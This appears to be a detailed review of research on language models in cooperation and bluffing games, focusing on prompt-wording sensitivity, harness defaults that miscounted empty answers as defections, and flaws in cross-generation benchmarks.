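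If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group that wants the highest expected payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 units above it. Above that risk, the game is partly a coordination problem, because a player whose contribution is needed to reach the target can gain by contributing. At p = 0, a contribution reduces the player's payoff and benefits nobody.

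Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five recent models, ten games per condition. They had copies of the same model play together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. In a further test, they worded the prompt more neutrally and told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average total contribution per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
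|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when the risk of disaster was zero. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but stating the goal stopped most of these contributions. Even with the goal stated, Claude and Gemini contributed their full share at a 10 percent risk. This left them with about 20 units, when they could have expected 36 if nobody had contributed. Extreme caution might explain that choice, but it cannot explain contributing at zero risk. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a 90 percent risk and none did at 10 percent.

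The researchers also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying an equal share and reaching the target would earn more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. A comprehension quiz would therefore not have revealed the problem. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap in Akata and colleagues' tests, when it predicted that its partner would alternate but did not act on the prediction.

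Grok's groups always reached the target, but players kept contributing after the pool was full and ended with an average of only 5 units each. Qwen's groups reached the target only 2 percent of the time, because most players contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of Grok's excess contributions may have been errors in addition. Both models were versions without reasoning, and they came from different companies, so these results do not show that reasoning would have helped.

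### Human-like openings, but no decline

Bin Tareaf's August 2026 study compared models with people more directly. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, usually in 30 separate games per model. Each copy had 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player. People typically begin by contributing about half of their points and end at about 15 percent. Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching people if its average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the human figure.

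Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more by the end, three did not change, and only one contributed less. Gemma 2 9B's contributions rose from 50 to 99 percent, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 15 percent to zero.

Contributing half in the first round is weak evidence that a model resembles people. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first round and still averaged half in the last, so it could just be picking the middle of the range. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced the human decline well, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent.

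Bin Tareaf then let players pay to punish each other. In the human experiment used for comparison, this option raised contributions, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53 percentage points. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest drops.

The only reasoning-trained model in this study, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, completed too few public goods games to compare. It stood out in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer. When Bin Tareaf guaranteed 40 points for rejecting, of the twelve models, only this one rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted those of 40 or more. One small model is not enough to establish a pattern, but here reasoning training went along with a better response to incentives.

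### What group games add

An exploited player in a two-player game can retaliate by defecting, which hurts only the exploiter, but withholding a contribution in a public goods game hurts everyone, including those who contributed. Group games therefore test whether models can respond to free-riders without discouraging the other contributors. The option to punish adds another test, which several models failed by destroying more value through punishment than they gained from it.

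Mixed groups can also show how much depends on one member. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and one of Qwen3-235B reached Huynh and colleagues' target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never missed it. Gemini contributed exactly its share, which left no margin when Qwen skipped the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than necessary and could better absorb the loss. A ranking based on self-play would have placed Gemini's exact contributions above Claude's small surplus.

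High and low contributions are both hard to interpret. Suppose four players play a single round in which the pool is multiplied by m. Each point contributed returns m/4 points to every player, or m points to the group. The table shows what four kinds of player would do.

| Player | m below 1 | m between 1 and 4 | m above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the most for the group | Keeps | Contributes | Contributes |
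| Wants the most for itself | Keeps | Keeps | Contributes |
| Contributes by default | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Keeps by default | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Public goods experiments normally use only the middle range, where you can't tell a generous player from one that contributes by default, or a selfish player from one that always keeps its points. Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game corresponds to the first column and exposed four models that would otherwise have looked cooperative.

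Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5 with seven players. All three fall in the middle range when everyone joins the same institution. Llama 3.3 contributed between 18.7 and 18.8 of its 20 tokens at each multiplier, as either a generous player or one that contributes by default would. o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though a player then lost less by contributing and the group gained more. Neither generosity nor self-interest would explain this drop, though the result at 2.5 comes from a single run.

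## Audits: missing answers and changed wording

The studies so far treat a recorded defection as a move the model chose. In one set of games from 2026, however, most of one model's recorded moves were defections that the harness filled in when the model returned an empty answer. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe how this happened in their own work. The article corrects a version they posted in March and withdraws several of that version's main results.

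### How silence became a strategy

In February 2026, the two researchers had seven models play 1,855 games of five kinds, for about $80. Of these games, 400 were prisoner's dilemmas, with the usual payoffs and a chance to exchange messages before every move. One of the models was Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The harness limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Hidden reasoning counts toward this limit, so a reasoning model can reach it before writing anything visible. Kimi K2 returned an empty answer for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves in the prisoner's dilemma (78 percent). The harness recorded each empty answer as a defection and continued the game without giving a warning.

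The first version of the article credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", but the corrected counts suggest that this pattern came from missing answers. Roughly 30 percent of Kimi K2's answers were empty in the first two rounds, and roughly 90 percent in rounds nine and ten, perhaps because a longer history gave it more to reason about. In the records, this increase looks like a player defecting more often as the game goes on.

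This kind of error is especially misleading in comparisons over time. If a model cooperates in a share c of the moves it answers, and a share f of its answers are empty, its recorded cooperation rate is (1 − f)c. A model that cooperates in 90 percent of the moves it answers but leaves 78 percent of its answers empty gets a recorded rate of about 20 percent. An equally cooperative older model that answers directly gets 90 percent. The apparent drop in cooperation would be due entirely to the token limit.

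The direction of the error depends on the default move. In an auction, the harness replaced unusable bids with half of the item's value to the bidder. That is the best bid in theory, so Kimi K2 looked like an excellent bidder, although 89 percent of its bids were unusable.

### Removing the defaults

Pechon-Elkins and Chun built a validity mask, a list that marks every recorded move as valid or invalid. A move is valid if it matches the action they could recover from the model's raw answer. An empty answer is always invalid, and so is a cut-off answer if the harness overwrote its action. A model kept its rating in a game only if at least half of its moves were valid. Kimi K2 lost its rating in the prisoner's dilemma because only 22 percent of its moves there were valid.

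The table shows how much the empty answers had lowered the cooperation rate of all seven models together.

| Rounds | Empty answers | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 10% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 13% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 15% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 15% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 15% | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Most of the apparent decline disappears, but the last column needs caution because it leaves out only empty answers, a weaker test than the full mask. Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of tokens partway through an answer, and 23 percent of its moves in this game fail the mask but seem to remain in the column.

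Leaving out the empty answers also assumes that they would have resembled the others, but a model might think longest when it is considering a defection. If Kimi K2 and the others had cooperated in every missing move of the last five rounds, the overall cooperation rate would have been 91 percent. If they had defected in every one, it would have been 76 percent, and the true rate could be anywhere in between. Kimi K2's partners were also responding to defections that it had never chosen, so some of the remaining decline may be their retaliation.

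The defaults distorted the ratings too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated the models by games won, on a scale like that used in chess, where a 50-point lead means about a 57 percent chance of winning. Counting wins rewards defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defected whenever it failed to answer was unbeatable. No other model scored a point against Kimi K2 in the win-loss count. Removing the invalid results raised the other six models' ratings by 116 to 144 points.

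Most of that rise comes from how the ratings are scaled. They average 1,500, so removing one very strong player raises all the others. The gaps between the six remaining models changed by no more than 28 points, and only the top two swapped places. The distortion was greater in a bluffing game, where the default move was weak and two models usually failed to answer. Easy wins against them had inflated the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 163 points to 29 after the correction, although both models had answered most of the time.

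The first version's main finding, a strong negative correlation between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence, no longer held. Only four models had enough valid data in both games. Their correlation was −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or near zero.

### Two wrong yardsticks

Even with perfect data, the first version would have compared the models with the wrong theoretical predictions. It said that the prisoner's dilemma lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, and that both players knew the maximum. The researchers therefore used backward induction and treated constant defection as the theoretical benchmark. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed only the current round number. Backward induction does not apply when the players don't know the maximum.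 Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report the cooperation rate without comparing it to any equilibrium.

The bluffing game had a different problem. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the honest player gains 2.

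If p is the chance that a claim is a bluff, a challenge is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p = 1/3. In the equilibrium the researchers computed, players bluff just often enough to keep their opponents indifferent between challenging and not challenging. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, and a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, choosing each number half the time. Everyone else is honest. The probability that a player has a 1 and claims 6 is therefore 1/12, and the probability that a player has a 6 and claims it is 1/6, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff.

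Players with 1 or 2 always bluff, and those with 3 never do. The bluff rate is therefore two thirds among players with low numbers (1 to 3) and one third among all players. The first version used a target of 0.340 for players with low numbers, derived from payoffs that the game did not use, and reported that the models came within 4 percent of it. The recorded rate fell to 0.344 in the last two rounds only because empty answers were replaced with a default move that never bluffed. Among non-empty answers, the rate was 0.515.

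The theoretical target and the data on the model's behavior were both wrong, yet they matched almost perfectly. Such a match is usually reassuring, but it doesn't replace reading some of the answers.

### Three descriptions of the same bluffing game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the wording of the bluffing game affected how often models bluffed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each played ten games against copies of themselves under three descriptions: the original, a formal academic version, and a minimal version that gave little more than the payoffs. The table shows how often they bluffed with a low number.

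| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.674 | 0.650 |

The first version reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new descriptions and concluded that rewording eliminated bluffing. The harness had recorded the moves correctly, but the analysis tried to read them from a field that the reworded runs had not saved, and it reported the missing results as zero.

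The corrected result is almost the opposite. Rewording made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often and left Claude Haiku's rate unchanged. Claude Haiku bluffed far more than GPT-4o-mini under the original description, but slightly less under the other two. Each rate is based on about 100 moves and has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The researchers point out two differences besides the style of the descriptions. Only the original used the word "bluff", with a worked example. The new descriptions showed the range of legal claims for the player's own number, such as 2 to 6, which made the room for bluffing more obvious. The test cannot show whether GPT-4o-mini avoided bluffing because of the word or because the original description did not make that room clear enough, though either may be the reason.

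### Persona, story and history

Wording also affects cooperation in social dilemmas. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that how much people cooperate in the same prisoner's dilemma depends on whether its name suggests a community or a market, and Lorè and Heydari reported similar effects in language models in 2024. Ye, Cao and colleagues measured wording effects in newer models in two 2026 audits, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and, five months later, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The second audit extends the first with nearly the same set-up, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

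In both audits, four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2) played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs and a known end. Each model played against a copy of itself and four simple programs: tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and a random player. The researchers ran every condition 30 times and changed one part of the prompt at a time.

The researchers first varied the format of the persona, a short description of the player as strategic, focused on its long-term payoff and alert to patterns it could exploit in its opponent. They wrote it as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a small table. Next, they varied the description of the game. A standard version used the usual game-theory terms, a moral version contrasted cooperating fairly with exploiting the other person, and a third described the options in terms of risk. Finally, they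 showed the history of play as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

The October audit results below show the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when a model played a copy of itself. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | History format |
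|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2* | 19.3* | 6.2* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7* | 3.3* | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7* | 8.8* | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98 percent of its moves with the paragraph and 23 percent with the list. The confidence interval for this drop runs from 62 to 88 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The list gives staying competitive its own line, while the paragraph mentions it at the end of a sentence. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the table also gives it a separate line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy about 97 percent of the time when given the table.

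Changing the game's description had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models. Compared with the standard version, the moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, had almost no effect on Claude Haiku's and may have lowered Gemini's. The risk version changed more than the story, because it also labeled cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", although defecting guarantees at least 1 point and cooperating can earn nothing.

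Gemini's 13.8-point difference for the history format is larger than GPT-5.2's 6.2 points but is not significant, because Gemini's runs varied more. Thirty runs were too few to tell whether the format matters for Gemini.

GPT-5.2's cooperation also differed unexpectedly between two tests that used the same paragraph persona, which the audits do not discuss. In the persona test, it cooperated 98 percent of the time. In the test of game descriptions, it cooperated at most 80.7 percent of the time with the standard version, because the moral version raised its rate by 19.3 points. The prompts may explain the difference. The general prompt template calls only for "a reasonable action", but the published text of the standard version includes a sentence instructing the player to maximize its total points. Pal and colleagues had found that a sentence like this can change a model's whole strategy.

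Ye and colleagues used the fallback that had caused the trouble with Kimi K2. If the harness could not read an answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. The harness logged these failures, but neither audit reports how often they occurred. The failures probably do not explain the main result, since the models had to answer in the same short format with every persona. The code and data are public, so anyone can check.

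### Effects depend on the opponent

In the October audit, Ye and colleagues also tested whether a change in the prompt has a larger effect when two models play each other. They measured how much a new persona format changed a model's cooperation with each of the four programs, and averaged the sizes of those changes, ignoring direction. They then compared that average with the change when the model played a copy of itself. The table shows both figures in percentage points for two changes of format.

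| Model | Paragraph to list: programs | Paragraph to list: own copy | Paragraph to table: programs | Paragraph to table: own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Replacing the paragraph with a list had a larger effect in play between copies than against the programs for three models, and a smaller effect for DeepSeek. The audit's main text focuses on this comparison. With the table format, however, the effects on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were much weaker between copies than against the programs. Whether play between copies amplifies an effect therefore depends on the change as well as the model.

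In the May audit, GPT-5.2's average scores against always-cooperate show how often it cooperated, because each defection against this program earns 2 points more than cooperating. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, the largest difference possible, so it must have defected every time with the table and cooperated every time with the paragraph. With the list, it cooperated about 73 percent of the time. Against its own copy, it cooperated nearly every time with both the table and the paragraph, and far less often with the list. A test that used only always-cooperate would therefore identify the table as the persona that makes GPT-5.2 least cooperative, while a test that used only self-play would identify the list.

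Amplification would not be surprising, because both copies receive the new persona and may become quicker to defect, and each defection can provoke another. The always-cooperate and always-defect programs never react to the model's moves. But the prompts also differed between the two settings. Against a program, the model was told that its opponent followed a fixed policy. Against its copy, it was told that the other player was a model with the same kind of prompt. A player that expects its opponent to reason as it does has a reason to cooperate that it lacks against a fixed program. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of playing a responsive partner and knowing about it. Giving the model the same description of its opponent in both settings would separate them.

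### Labels, suggested answers and languages

Renaming the options can change how often a model cooperates. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated with their own copies in all 50 rounds when they had to answer immediately and the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". The much smaller Llama 3 8B defected almost every time. Removing the name of the game or multiplying the payoffs did not change this, but replacing the two option names with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation. Someone who tested only the original labels could conclude that larger models are more cooperative, when much of the difference depends on how the models respond to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

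The researchers also estimated which action the small model favored after each of its 32 layers. It favored defection for the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 percent near the end and fell to 39 percent in the last layer. Llama 3 70B showed a similar late rise, but its last layer reduced the probability only to 82 percent. The word "Cooperate" seems to push both models toward cooperation, with more of that effect remaining in Llama 3 70B's final answer. Reasoning in writing before answering also weakened the effect, and Llama 3 70B then defected almost throughout.

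A harness can also influence a model by showing it an answer in advance. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in two one-shot group games. In one, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource that loses value as they take more. The prompt already contained a number, which the model could change.

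The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling its answers many times. For each suggested number, they measured how much its probability changed when the prompt included the suggestion. Suggesting a number usually made it more likely, even when the number was 26 tokens, for which there is no strategic or moral argument. The size of the effect depended heavily on the sentence around the number. Telling the model to select whatever number it preferred weakened the effect in both games. Some models followed the suggestion closely with one sentence and almost ignored it with another, so Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow suggestions is a property of the model and prompt together.

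Translation is another form of rewording. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models played with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives the same. Their cooperation rates differed between languages, as did their reactions to the scaling. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the player's objective differently, so the language itself may not have caused these differences.

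### When two versions trade places

In the audits, changing the prompt's wording affected some models much more than others. The list persona lowered the cooperation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku with their own copies by more than 75 points, and DeepSeek's by about 1. A benchmark that uses one fixed prompt may therefore get the differences between versions wrong. If a new wording changed every model's cooperation rate by the same amount, those differences would be right even if all the scores were too high or too low.

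Suppose that an old and a new version of a model have the following cooperation rates under two wordings of the same game.

| Version | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 60% |
| New | 50% | 80% |
| Change | −20 points | +20 points |

A benchmark would show the new version as less cooperative than the old one if it used wording A, but more cooperative if it used wording B. Each result would be correct for its own prompt. A benchmark that averaged the two wordings would show no overall change, because the average is 65 percent for each version. Switching from wording A to wording B lowers the old version's rate by 10 points and raises the new version's by 30. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the wording depends on the version.

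Detecting the interaction between model version and wording requires testing additional wordings, because more games with the same prompt would not reveal it. With 1,000 single-round games per version under wording A, the margin of error for the change between versions would be about 4 points either way, but the conclusion would still reverse under wording B. The number of wordings needed depends on how much the change between versions varies across wordings.

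GPT-4 seems to have been either slightly less cooperative than GPT-3.5 or far more so, depending on how the game was described. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma described as a business meeting and in the same game described as a conversation between friends. The paper takes its rates from charts published by Lorè and Heydari, without running any models, and then shrinks the estimated effects by an arbitrary 30 percent as a precaution. Before that adjustment, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 9 percent of the business games and GPT-4 in none. In the version with friends, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 32 percent and GPT-4 in 99 percent. The gap between the models in the business version is small and depends on an accurate reading of a chart, but the gap in the friends version is too large for any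 plausible reading error to remove.

Keeping the prompt fixed is still necessary, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the prompt alone. But the result then applies only to that prompt. To support the broader claim that a new version is more cooperative, researchers need to run both versions with other wordings while both are still available. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o-mini, so nobody can now test whether the word "bluff" caused its honest behavior.

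## Affonso's comparison of 25 models across generations

In April 2026, Affonso gave the same prompts to 25 models from seven developers, including successive versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas the audits had mostly kept the models fixed and changed the wording. The study cost about $1,950 and is the fullest attempt so far to use these games as a benchmark for new releases. Affonso concludes that the models play competitive and coordination games about equally well but differ enormously in how often they cooperate, and warns that a company's next model may cooperate far more or far less than its last.

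### The prompts and the games

Affonso reuses Akata and colleagues' prompt format and tells the models in advance how many rounds there will be, usually ten. The temperature is 1.0, so a model's answers can vary between repeats.

The harness replaced the options' names with a pair of letters, such as J and F or Q and X. It drew one of six pairs for each trial (one complete game) and shuffled the order of the two options every round. The shuffling fixes a weakness of Pal and colleagues' prompts, which always listed the cooperative option first. A model that always picks the first option would now cooperate in about half the rounds instead of all of them.

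The description of the shuffling is inconsistent. According to the methods section, the labels change between trials and only their order changes between rounds. But the supplement gives an example in which J means "cooperate" in one round and F means "cooperate" in the next. If that happened and the history showed only letters, a model that copied its partner's last letter could have chosen the opposite of its partner's action. Several models reciprocated too reliably for this to have confused them, but it might have confused weaker ones.

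The 38 games include auctions, bargaining, coordination and trust games. Ten make up the cooperation category: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a commons game, the diner's dilemma and the El Farol bar game. In the diner's dilemma, people split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish costs 5 and is worth 5 to the diner, while the expensive one costs 15 and is worth 12. With two diners, switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one gives a diner 7 more in value but adds only 5 to their share of the bill. If both order the expensive dish, each ends up 3 worse off than if both had ordered the cheap one.

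Two of the ten games are not social dilemmas. In the commons game, players harvest from a shared resource, and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. The group does best by taking exactly 70, and no player can then gain by taking more. Players may disagree about how to divide the 70 units, but self-interest doesn't reduce the total. In the El Farol game, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 percent of the players go, so each player wants to do what most others don't.

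In three of the prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, but the temptation payoff is 5, 6 or 7. When it is 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation rate is only 50 percent. When it is 6, players average 3 points either way.

### Two experiments in one

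Affonso ran two different designs, mainly because the largest models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial as the cheapest ones.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, mostly small and cheap | 9 frontier models |
| Opponents | Each other, their own copies and fixed programs | Fixed programs only |
| Trials per combination of players and game | 5 | 1 |

The fixed programs for the prisoner's dilemma were always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and nine others. One of them played at random.

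The trial totals in the abstract and the methods section don't match. The methods section gives 54,560 trials for the first design and about 3,300 for the second, or nearly 58,000 in total. The abstract gives 51,906, and the counts for individual models add up to that number, with 47,969 in the first design and 3,937 in the second. By these counts, the first design is 12 percent smaller than the methods section describes and the second is about 19 percent larger. The 54,560 may be the number of trials Affonso planned.

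This matters most for the nine frontier models, which should all have played the same number of games because each combination had one trial. Their totals range from 304 for Gemini 3 Pro to 521 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the models that played only against fixed programs did not all have the same schedule.

### Similar coordination, different cooperation

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but the gap of 70 percentage points is easier to interpret, because ratios become very large when the smaller number is close to zero. The same two models defected in 98.5 and 28.5 percent of their moves, only a 3.5-fold difference.

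Affonso compares the spread across games using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, a category for games that require reasoning several steps ahead. Cooperation varied much more between models, with a coefficient of about 0.5 for the published rates.

It is less clear that the models are equally skilled. The coordination score measures how often the two players make the same choice. The coordination games include matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so a high score can't mean that both played well.

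The supplement gives the wrong solution to a game in the strategic depth category. Two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. Both get what they asked for if the requests total 20 or less, but this never happens because the lowest possible total is 22. Otherwise, the lower request is paid and the higher one gets nothing, while equal requests are split. Each player therefore wants to ask for slightly less than the other until both ask for 11. The supplement gives the equilibrium as 15, so a model that reasoned correctly would appear to be off by four dollars.

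The cooperation rates also probably cover fewer games than the supplement states. They are based on 7,668 trials, and each trial contributes exactly nine pairs of consecutive rounds to the analysis of how models respond to each other. Every trial must therefore have lasted ten rounds, which rules out the El Farol game because it lasts twenty.

The total number of trials is also too small for ten games. In the first design, matches between the 16 models and their copies would require 6,800 trials, and matches against the 13 programs would add at least 4,160 for the prisoner's dilemmas alone. The published rates include only 6,993 trials from this design, about what four or five games would produce. The four prisoner's dilemmas and the diner's dilemma are the only ten-round games in the category with two options, so the rates probably come mostly from the prisoner's dilemma. This makes them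 easier to interpret than an average that included the commons and El Farol games.

### The OpenAI and Google series

Affonso reports that the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations of OpenAI models, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The table rearranges the published rates so that each row contains models of one size class, from oldest to newest.

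| Series | Design | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | First | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | First | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | Second | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | First | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Second | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
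| Anthropic, Sonnet | Second | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Second | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

The headline decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models runs from a Mini model to a Nano model, so it mixes differences in size with changes over time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4.1 Mini was released together with GPT-4.1 Nano, the company's first Nano model. The Mini cooperated 23 points more often than the Nano, and a difference in generation can't explain that gap.

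The decline within the Mini series is still large, at 44 points. Differences in opponents can't explain it, because when an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for GPT-4o Mini.

The models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists medium reasoning effort as the default for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, although Affonso classifies both as models that don't use reasoning. The older Mini models answer without hidden reasoning. The largest drop in the series, from 38.5 to 6.3 percent, therefore coincided with both a new generation and the switch to reasoning.

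According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 does not reason by default and accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Its 48.4 percent was therefore probably measured without reasoning, like the 53.7 percent for GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals overlap considerably (40 to 57 percent and 45 to 62 percent), so there is no clear decline when size, opponents and reasoning are all roughly matched.

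GPT-5.3, which came between them, cooperated in only 23 percent of its moves. Affonso writes only "GPT-5.3", so it is hard to know which model this was. Ticong reported in *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* that developers could use the ChatGPT version as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, and OpenAI also had a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The name "GPT-5.4" is less ambiguous because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists a single dated snapshot, from 5 March 2026.

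Google's Flash series has the same weakness, but its cooperation moved in the opposite direction. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 3 Flash reasons at a high level by default, and users cannot turn off reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso lists both as non-thinking models. If they ran with the default settings, more reasoning accompanied more cooperation in the Flash series and less in OpenAI's Mini series.

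Comparisons of two models with and without reasoning also suggest that reasoning had little effect in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5 and 26.5 percent. This second comparison is less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons by default, so both versions may have been reasoning unless the harness or the service that relayed the requests turned it off.

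Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. Google's rise in cooperation therefore did not continue in its larger models, and someone comparing only the Pro models would conclude that Google's models were becoming less cooperative.

The low starting point may also depend on the models being told when the game would end. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of its moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, where games had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, but in only 28.5 percent in Affonso's ten-round games. The opponents and instructions also differed. Still, part of the rise in cooperation across Google's models could come from a change in how they handle a known last round, not in how readily they cooperate in general.

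Affonso also makes an arithmetic mistake in warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The upgrade lowers cooperation from 50.3 to 6.3 percent, about eightfold, and raises defection from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, which is not quite double. The 33 seems to come from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's.

### Different opponents for small and large models

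Differences in opponents, rather than size, may explain some or all of the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's smaller and larger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 40 percent of its moves, compared with 69 to 71.5 percent for the four Sonnet and Opus models. Haiku was in the first design, where it played against GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models that nearly always defected. The larger Claude models were in the second design and played only against programs, many of which reward cooperation.

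A reciprocating player's cooperation rate can depend heavily on its opponents. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times against always-cooperate and once against always-defect. If 20 percent of its opponents always defect and the rest always cooperate, its cooperation rate is 82 percent. If half always defect, the rate drops to 55 percent, even though its strategy is the same.

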